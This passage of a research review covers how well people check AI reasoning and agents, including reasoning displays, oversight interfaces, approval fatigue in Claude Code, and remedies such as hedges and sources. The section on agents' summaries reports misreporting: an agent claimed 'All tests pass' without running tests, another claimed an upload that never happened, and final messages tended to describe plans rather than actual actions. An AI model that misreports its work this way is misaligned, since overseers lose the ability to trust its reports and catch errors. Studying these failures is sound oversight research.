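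The visual displays did not help people judge whether the model's answer was correct. Participants judged 17 of 18 answers correctly with the raw text, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy for any display to make a difference. For example, most adults can work out without reading a trace how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. Participants were also about equally confident with all three displays, so the data don't support Felder and colleagues' suggestion that such displays calibrate trust by exposing the model's loops and redundant checks. Participants gave the reasoning a median of 5 out of 5 for logical soundness when they saw it as blocks, and 4 when they saw it as raw text. This difference may be due to chance, but if it is real, it is a warning that a display can make the same reasoning seem sounder.

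### Finding and correcting errors

The best evidence that a new interface can improve people's performance comes from *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). In this study, 125 students checked ten solutions to school math problems, nine of which contained a planted error. Each student saw one of four formats. Three of the formats had buttons for moving through the solution, unlike the static ones that Lim and colleagues compared.

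| Format | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text in steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program-like code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Students did significantly better with each interactive format than with plain text. The number of solutions they judged correctly did not differ significantly among the interactive formats, so there is no firm evidence that a graph is best. No two formats differed significantly in time. The paper reports the same overall test result (H = 13.12, p = 0.004) for accuracy, error location and time, which is very unlikely to be right for all three. The pairwise comparisons are separate tests and do not have this problem.

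The first column of results is weak evidence for the interactive formats, because each student saw only one correct solution. A student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. The interactive formats could therefore have raised scores just by making students more willing to call a solution wrong. The study can also hardly measure how often students rejected correct solutions. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and say that a balanced test of all nine error types would have tired the students. The gain in identifying the faulty step is more convincing, because rejecting every solution would not help a student locate the error.

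It is unclear which feature helped, because the interactive formats also listed the key numbers from the problem and gave each variable its own colour, and the plain text did neither. Students may have caught errors by comparing a step with the list of numbers. If so, adding the list to plain text might work nearly as well.

Students' opinions matched their results reasonably well. They rated the graph highest for helping them identify errors, and they were most successful with it. The researchers did not ask about trust.

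People found Schröppel's linked steps easier to use, but the steps did not help them judge solutions and did not clearly help them correct mistakes. Participants who thought a solution was wrong could comment on the faulty step and have the model redo the rest. Of the 37 people with linked steps, 13 recognised at least one of the AI's two mistakes, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary text. Among those who recognised at least one, feedback led to a correct answer for 36% of the AI's mistakes with linked steps and 60% with ordinary text.

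Neither difference is conclusive. The first has a p-value of about 0.08, and the second comes from only 37 people. But both are in the wrong direction for an interface meant to help people correct the AI. Schröppel suggests that length may be the cause, since the solutions with linked steps were about three times as long because each step repeated the context a reader would need to check it on its own.

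Vis-CoT users seem to have corrected far more mistakes, although both studies drew problems from the same collection of school math. The models may explain the difference. Pather and colleagues used Llama 2, a 2023 model that got about a quarter of the problems wrong, often through a simple arithmetic slip or a misread condition. Schröppel used Llama 3.3, which got only about 5% wrong and may have made mistakes that were also harder to notice. If so, an editable graph would improve accuracy much less with a current model, even if people still enjoyed the feeling of control and rated it just as highly.

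### When a display lowers trust

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested a display that made people trust the AI less. In the study, 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written drafts about four papers on Mars exploration, and could ask a chatbot questions about the papers as they worked. For one draft, they used an ordinary interface that linked the chatbot's sentences to passages in the papers.

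For the other draft, they used PaperTrail, which splits the chatbot's answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them. It shows which claims in the answer the papers support, and red cards list relevant claims that the answer left out. Such omissions were the errors that Park and colleagues' participants missed most often.

| Measure | Ordinary interface | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
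| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the edits and final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.44). The drops in trust and usability were significant, but the differences in reliance and confidence were not.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute the gap between trust and behaviour partly to time pressure. They advised participants to spend about 20 minutes on each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One participant reported depending on the AI more because time was short.

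Another possible explanation is the design of the task. PaperTrail marked up the chatbot's answers but not the draft participants were editing. People who learn that a chatbot leaves things out may become wary of it but still not know which sentence of the draft to change.

The reliance score also doesn't reflect the quality of the edits, because it measures only how much of the draft's wording survived. A researcher who checked every sentence, found them all correct and changed nothing would count as fully reliant, while one who replaced true statements with false ones would count as less reliant.

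Whether the lower trust is a success depends on which answers people trusted less. Suppose half of an AI's answers are right, and people rate their trust in every answer at 5 out of 7. One display lowers trust in the wrong answers to 3 and leaves trust in the right ones at 5. Another lowers trust in every answer to 4. Average trust falls to 4 with both displays, but only the first helps people decide which answers to reject.

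The PaperTrail study cannot distinguish these cases because the researchers did not measure how accurate the chatbot's answers were or ask participants how much they trusted each one. Martin-Boyle and colleagues warn that always lowering trust would be a poor goal, since people might stop using a system that could help them.

Some of the drop in trust may have had little to do with accuracy. A short answer has to leave out most of what four papers contain, so even a good one can produce a column of red cards. PaperTrail's lower usability may also have reduced trust. Participants who found an interface more usable also trusted the AI more, with a correlation of 0.74 for the ordinary interface and 0.73 for PaperTrail. Some complained about clutter and slow responses, and may have trusted the AI less as a result. Vis-CoT raises the opposite concern, that a pleasant interface may have led participants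 to trust the model more than they should have.

One result hints that PaperTrail changed how people worked. With the ordinary interface, people who trusted the AI more left more of the draft unchanged (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail the correlation was only 0.06. Participants may have judged the text on its merits instead of following their general attitude to AI. But with 26 people, the true correlation with PaperTrail could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.3 and 0.4. Greater caution might also affect behaviour later, for example by making a researcher check a draft again before submitting it, which a 20-minute task would not capture.

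### What the studies measured

The table compares each new display with the ordinary one in the same study. The last column shows whether the researchers reported trust separately for right and wrong answers.

| Study | Participants | Perceived usability | Trust | Performance | Trust split by right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pather and colleagues | 24 | Higher | Higher | More correct answers | No |
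| Pang and colleagues | 16 | Higher for control and sense-making | Not measured | Not measured | No |
| Felder and colleagues | 18 | Higher | Only confidence in own judgment, similar | Better summaries, but no gain in judging answers | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 | Higher | Not measured | More errors found | No |
| Schröppel | 80 | Higher | No clear difference | No clear difference | No |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | 26 | Lower | Lower | Only the amount of editing, no clear difference | No |

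## How well do people check agents that act over many steps?

An agent that browses the web or writes code can take dozens of actions before its user has a result to judge. Its action trace is usually longer than the reasoning for a single problem. The agent also makes choices the user didn't specify, such as which website to trust, and the user's goal may change during the task. In most of the experiments below, people missed about half or more of the agent's errors, and they were often highly confident in the result.

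### Unstated assumptions and shifting goals

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays a plan, a description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants had the agent do three tasks at once: add a Hawaiian pizza to an online order, collect tuna recipes, and work out how much a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year would save with annual passes. Participants could edit the plan or take over the browser at any time, but ten of the twelve completed attempts at the aquarium task still ended with a wrong answer, compared with five of ten for the recipes and one of nine for the pizza.

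In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed this, one because the agent asked and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Such assumptions are easy to miss, like the omissions in Park and colleagues' experiment.

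The correct answer was not always clear. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and of the three people who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. Some participants changed their goal after seeing results, for example by adding dishes after seeing the menu. One accepted five of the six tuna recipes as good enough. The researchers adjusted their criteria for such changes, but a study with a fixed answer key would count some satisfied users as having missed an error.

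Participants also found the traces long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. Even then, they did not always follow up. One person noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

### How a reasonable process hides errors

In the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three shorter displays of finished tasks. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions, and another was a written justification with citations that opened screenshots. The third listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants judged three outputs with each display, of which two were wrong, and could always open the full trace.

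| Display | Wrong outputs judged correctly | Right outputs judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The gap between 39% and 65% is only six judgments (9 of 23 against 15 of 23) and could be due to chance (p is about 0.14 on Fisher's exact test). Each display was also tested on different tasks, so the errors may have been easier to find in the tasks with the list.

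When participants accepted a wrong output, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they might have done much the same. But an agent can plan sensible steps and still make a mistake in one of them. For the aquarium question, the steps might be to find the ticket prices, multiply by four and subtract the cost of the passes. A flowchart of these steps would look right even if the agent had guessed one of the prices.

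Looking at the process helps when the agent has skipped a step. One participant caught an error by noticing that the agent had skipped a required check of whether a review's author had a child. People also had difficulty without the process, going back to the full trace eight times when they had the list of requirements, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. A supervisor therefore needs the sequence of actions to understand what happened and the details of each action to know whether it was correct.

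### Higher confidence in missed errors

For the third study, the researchers added the list of requirements and assumptions to the full trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged four outputs with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half the outputs in each condition were wrong. The counts in the first two rows below are calculated from the published averages.

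| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right outputs accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Outputs judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong output (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right output (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The increase in accuracy amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48. The effect size (g) is 0.18, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Both additional correct judgments were acceptances of correct outputs, so people caught no more errors with the new interface.

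The new interface made people more confident in the errors they missed (g = 0.85, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 1.88). With the ordinary trace, people were much less sure of the wrong outputs they accepted than of the right ones, which could have prompted them to check again. With the new interface, they were about equally sure of both. This would be a serious drawback, but the evidence is weak because each average for wrong outputs comes from only 11 judgments and the interval barely excludes zero.

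The ticks may explain the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand to match the agent's trace, including its mistakes, so the interface showed a green tick beside requirements that the trace wrongly described as met. A reader could easily mistake these ticks for an independent check.

People who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 without it, but this difference could be due to chance. Many participants repeated the task themselves in the browser, which may have hidden differences between the displays. Several said they would not make so much effort in everyday life.

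### Approving plans and actions

People can also supervise an agent before it acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 online participants used a GPT-3.5 agent for six everyday tasks in a simulation. About half could edit the agent's plan and, independently, about half could approve or correct each action, which made four groups.

Participants said whether they trusted the plan to give a correct outcome and, later, whether they trusted the execution. The researchers called trust in a plan calibrated if a person trusted a fully correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. Trust in the plan was calibrated in 50% or 51% of cases in every group, and trust in the execution in 64% to 66%. Neither form of involvement significantly improved calibration overall.

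In the task-level results, people's trust depended little on the plan. The table covers the group that could not change the plan or the actions. The trust figures are calculated from the published calibration rates.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Correct outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
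| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of people trusted the flawed plans and 87% trusted the correct ones. He et al. suggest that plausible plans misled people. However, the quality of a plan was a poor guide to the outcome. The agent usually repaid the credit card correctly despite the flawed plan, and usually chose an unsuitable itinerary for Japan despite the correct one. People who trusted the credit card plan counted as miscalibrated, although most of them were right about the outcome.

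Seeing the execution helped some people. In the currency task, the user had asked for two transactions, but the plan put both in one step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it left out one of the transactions. The share of the group that trusted the agent's work fell from 89% for the plan to 52% for the result, so about half trusted a result with a transaction missing.

Letting people edit plans did not clearly help. Edits slightly improved the currency plan but made all three correct plans worse on average. When people could not edit the plan, letting them approve or correct actions raised the success rate for the Japan trip from 6% to 23%. Over all six tasks, the agent was correct 54% of the time without human involvement and 56% when people could both edit plans and approve or correct actions. Involvement also increased people's workload. Current agents are far more capable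 than GPT-3.5, so the success rates are out of date, but people may trust a plausible plan just as readily.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared four strategies for supervising an agent on live websites, with 48 participants. The strategies differed in how they divided work between person and agent and how closely they involved the person. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not become correspondingly better at stopping such actions once they could see them. No strategy received the best ratings on every measure.

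### Checks that miss the defect

Software is a harder test of supervision because code can run without errors and still be wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave each of 36 people a coding agent and six programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed the task's checks in another two. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

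Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect (4.30 versus 4.12 in the first half of the study, and 4.22 versus 3.94 in the second).

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required checks, but much of this extra checking could not have revealed the defect. In one task, for example, the program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the total should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work would not necessarily do so.

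Of the 43 failures, 34 occurred because the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. In five more, the evidence was on the screen but the participant misread it. In the remaining four, the participant recognised the defect but failed to fix it. The number of checks someone ran, or the time they spent, would therefore be a poor measure of supervision. Participants spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but that includes the time spent fixing it.

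Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether a visible failure made people more careful. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the failure and the defect. This suggests that vigilance fades quickly, but the second figure comes from six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Overall, people fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

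In everyday work, developers may check agents less thoroughly than this. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company, Microsoft. The developers set limits for agents in advance, drafted plans with them and reviewed their output, but rarely watched the agents work. The researchers suspect this was because most developers gave their agents small, quick tasks.

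The developers used four shortcuts when reviewing output. They treated the plan as a record of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they did not know. One had released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit". Passing tests can mislead, as the silent defects show, and so can plans, as the currency task shows. But interviews cannot show how many errors the developers missed by using these shortcuts, and some developers were much stricter with code for important systems.

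### How often users approve and interrupt

The largest body of data on everyday supervision comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For a long time, it asked users for permission by default before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes how constant prompts lead to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, August 2026).

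The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show that users check poorly, because most of the commands were probably safe. Hyrax, a software vendor's blog, reports an Anthropic test in which human testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later rate is close to the 3% of all prompts that ordinary users reject, though the two groups may differ in other ways. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automatic filter by default, so it had an interest in the outcome.

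Users rejected plans far more often, 39% of the time. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully and click through prompts by reflex. That may be true, but users can also reject a sound plan to add a detail or because they have changed their minds. A high rejection rate therefore does not show that people reject the right plans. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants trusted flawed and correct plans about equally.

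Experienced users give the agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in a February 2026 Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Blockchain News reports that in the same study, the share exceeds 40% among users with 750 sessions, and interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

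Anthropic interprets the first trend as gradually growing trust, but adds that some users may simply be changing a default setting they never liked (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026, as reprinted in The Greek Courier). People whom the agent has served badly are also less likely to reach 750 sessions. The increase in interruptions could mean that experienced users watch more closely, but users who no longer approve each action can intervene only by interrupting. None of these figures measure whether users interrupted the agent when it was making a mistake.

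### Whether agents' summaries match what they did

Many users read the agent's message describing its work instead of the action trace. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such messages with automatic logs from 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, the agent's final message referred to 9.4% of the logged actions.

This figure mostly reflects how short the messages are. A typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims, and the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. The four claims could cover no more than 7% of the actions, even if one of them accurately summarised twenty edits. They also compared the log of the whole session with only the final message, although the agent may have described earlier work in earlier messages.

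False claims are a greater concern than brevity. In one session, the agent wrote "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any tests. In another, it reported uploading its changes to the shared copy of the code, but the log contained no upload.

It is unclear how common unsupported claims are. A language model judged that the log did not support 35% of all claims. The researchers checked a sample of 99 claims by hand and found support for 36% of them, while the model had found support for 67%, so they draw no conclusions from the model's verdicts. The 36% figure does not apply to claims in general, because the sample came from claims that simple matching rules could not settle. A claim may also be true without support in the log, for example if the user ran the tests.

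Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that the further an agent's log departed from its original plan, the more closely its final message resembled the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). To compare the three, they reduced each to a sequence of actions, using six types such as reading and writing.

Part of this correlation is built into the measure. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so any sequence that the message shares with the plan also appears in the log. The message can therefore be closer to the plan than to the log only if the agent departs from the plan, and some correlation would appear even if agents had no tendency to describe their plans as their actions. Still, the message was closer to the plan in 38.7% of the sessions where the researchers could compare the message, plan and log. A developer who checks the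 message against the plan may therefore find that they agree even though the agent did something else.

Users notice some of these discrepancies. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), users reported failures that included agents misrepresenting their actions. People who had experienced a failure rated it as more noticeable than people who only thought it plausible did. But people who miss a failure don't know they experienced it, so users' reports probably overstate how easy such failures are to notice.

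## Which interface changes bring trust closer to accuracy?

People who supervise an AI often skip checks that would have revealed an error, such as looking up a date or entering a refund. Skipping a check can be sensible, because checking takes effort and most answers are right. Designers can make checks easier, prompt people to make more of them, or have the AI show its uncertainty. All three have helped in experiments, but people often still accepted half or more of the wrong answers.

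### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people decide whether to check by weighing the effort against the benefit of being right. In a simple version of this account, a check is worth making when

cost of the check < chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × loss from accepting a wrong answer.

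Suppose an AI is wrong 20% of the time, and accepting a wrong answer takes up an hour of the supervisor's time later. A check that finds every error saves an average of 0.2 × 60 = 12 minutes per answer. The check isn't worth doing if it takes 15 minutes, but it is if a display shortens it to 5 minutes. If the 5-minute check finds only a third of the errors, it isn't worth doing, because it saves only 4 minutes. It also isn't worth doing if the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, because even a perfect check then saves only 3 minutes.

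The relevant loss is the supervisor's own. The insurance clerk in the first section spends her own time on every check, while customers bear much of the harm from a wrong decision. She may therefore check less than her employer or the customers would want, even if she weighs her own time and losses correctly.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI usually suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

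In easy and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit. In hard mazes, which take a long time to solve alone, it reduced overreliance and made people's final answers more accurate, so they had not simply become suspicious of every suggestion. Directions in words, such as "left, up, right", worked no better than the suggestion alone. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

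In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit. People evidently reject an answer when they can see it is wrong. But errors in reasoning traces, such as a wrong launch date, are rarely this visible.

### Explanations that help people verify an answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer. For example, people can quickly check a proposed route through a maze, even though solving the maze themselves would be slow. Highlighted words in a hotel review show what influenced the AI's verdict, but they don't help a reader establish whether the review is fake.

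By this argument, faithfulness hardly matters to someone who only has to accept or reject an answer. A route the AI made up afterwards would be as useful as the one it followed, provided it leads to the exit. Faithfulness still matters to someone who wants to change the answer by correcting a step. Verification also has a limit. A route that crosses a wall shows that the AI's argument fails, but the answer could still be right, because another route might lead to the same exit.

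Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, explanations helped the person and the AI together do better than either alone. Fok and Weld judged that the explanations let the person check the AI's answer in all five of these cases and in none of the other 24. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they classified the explanations themselves and could see each study's result. Both groups include written arguments, so putting an explanation into words is not enough to let people check the AI's answer.

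### Making people answer or wait first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test in which people saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw the suggestion only after answering on their own, waiting 30 seconds or pressing a button. The analysis covered 199 people.

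| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient chosen when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| Trust (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| Would like to use the system often (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not improve performance across all questions. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply that when it was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Forcing lowered acceptance of right suggestions by about 5 points and of wrong ones by 16. That corresponds to a rise in d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people probably got somewhat better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. These figures are rough because they come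 from rounded averages.

Even with forcing, people did much worse on questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI. Some of the benefit may have come from people ignoring the AI, since those who had to press a button to see its suggestion could choose not to.

The benefit differed between participants who enjoy demanding thinking more and those who enjoy it less. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers (the right ingredient and the best replacement) from 2% to 11% in the first group. In the second group, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

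Fernandes and colleagues later put a button before the AI's answer, also to make people think first. The button brought no visible benefit, although their study design could not isolate its effect.

### Hedged wording

An AI's answers can also express uncertainty in words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Everyone could look things up, and most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on half of the questions. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but".

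| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was right | 88.5% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 77.9% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33.0% | 47.8% | 40.1% | 64.7% |
| Correct overall | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| d′, from the first two rows | 0.76 | 1.24 | 0.96 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly improved people's overall accuracy. People rejected more of the AI's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. This is surprising because the researchers hedged answers at random, so the hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong.

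A possible explanation, from the cost-benefit account, is that a hedge makes an error seem more likely, so checking seems more worthwhile. People shown first-person hedges said they had searched the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the unhedged ones.

Within that group, however, d′ was about 1.3 for both hedged and unhedged answers. People accepted hedged answers somewhat less often, whether the answers were right or wrong. They may therefore have done better than the group without hedges because seeing the AI express doubt made them more careful with every answer. The separate results for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so this explanation needs to be tested separately.

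First-person hedges also made people less keen to use the system, but hardly changed how trustworthy they rated it. Impersonal hedges did not make people less keen to use it, but had a smaller effect on accuracy that was not statistically significant.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 88% of those that began "I'm sure it's". Sun and colleagues later found that confident wording also raised acceptance. Such wording can do harm if it does not match how likely the answer is to be right.

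### Wording matched to the model's confidence

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) tested a rule that uses a model's internal confidence to choose how certain its explanation sounds. Compared with the models' ordinary explanations, the chosen ones brought people's confidence closer to the models' actual accuracy. People's confidence also better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, as measured by the area under the curve. Both improvements occurred with all three language models in the study.

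This is a direct improvement in calibration and discrimination, whereas random hedges can improve them only by prompting people to check. But the researchers applied the rule to ratings they had already collected, so participants did not use a system that followed the rule throughout. People's confidence also generally remained less well calibrated than the models' confidence.

The method is limited by how well the model's confidence separates correct answers from errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports that the area under the curve for models' confidence is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, that corresponds to a d′ of about 0.7 to 1.5. To reduce its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, a model would have to discard more than half of its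 correct ones. A user who relies entirely on wording that matches the model's confidence will therefore still accept the errors the model is confident about.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources make a factual claim easier to check. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people that varied whether an AI's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, or both. Each person answered eight difficult two-option questions, and the AI was right on half of them.

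| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | Rated quality of justification, right / wrong answers (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | 2.58 / 2.81 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | 5.52 / 5.51 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | 4.45 / 3.90 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | 5.99 / 5.44 |

The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of pilot participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers often seemed more plausible.

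Explanations mainly made people more willing to accept any answer. They raised d′, a measure of how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, by 0.17, which is about the size of the standard error. People also rated the explanations for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51. Sources, in contrast, raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, increasing d′ by 0.48, about three times the standard error.

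Even with this gain, people shown sources alone answered only about 53% of the questions correctly, little better than a coin toss. One reason is that 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source and 24% of the time if they didn't. Careful people may be more likely to open sources, so opening them may not explain the whole difference.

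The sources in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Fake or irrelevant links might raise trust without helping anyone, since some participants wrote that answers seemed more credible just because they had sources. PaperTrail matches claims to passages, which should reduce the work of checking more than a plain link does.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves in ways that were visible without outside knowledge. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, along with populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones.

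Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. This would make checking easier, much as the blue route did in the maze. But none of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting would also lead people to reject right answers. The comparison also depends on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

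### Three remedies in one experiment

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three changes to GPT-4o's advice in an experiment with 400 people. One group saw a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". Another saw highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third got an argument that supported an answer without stating it, so they had to work the answer out. Everyone first answered two law school admission test questions and two questions about how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar, then saw the advice and answered again.

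The researchers measured appropriate reliance by dividing the share of right advice that people adopted by the share of wrong advice they adopted, counting only cases where they had first disagreed with the AI. This ratio can rise even if people get no better at telling right advice from wrong. If they adopt 60% of right advice and 40% of wrong advice, the ratio is 1.5. If they become more reluctant and adopt 30% and 15%, it rises to 2, although d′, which measures how well they tell the two apart, is about 0.5 both times.

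On the law school questions, only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio. With it, people adopted less wrong advice and more right advice. Highlighted words and unstated answers significantly reduced acceptance of wrong advice, but people also tended to adopt less right advice. On the jar questions, no change significantly improved the ratio.

The evidence does not yet show that a disclaimer is the best remedy. Six comparisons of this kind have roughly a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result even if nothing works. The disclaimer was also the same for right and wrong advice, so it could help only by making people check. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes, and each participant saw the disclaimer only four times.

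None of the changes significantly affected how many law school questions people got right after seeing the advice. Across all groups, accuracy rose from 36.0% to 46.1%, but it would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's. In some cases, people's confidence rose more after a wrong choice than after a right one.

Highlighting had the least effect on reliance and lowered people's opinions of the advice. This may be because a low probability for a word does not necessarily mean that the claim is doubtful. A model might assign similar probabilities to "launched" and "deployed" but a high probability to the wrong year. The highlighting would then draw attention to the harmless word and away from the error. When answers were left unstated, people needed significantly more time to work out what the AI was recommending.

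### Do people dislike the designs that help them?

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. If this is generally true, developers who choose displays by user ratings will tend to choose ones that lead users to miss more of the AI's errors.

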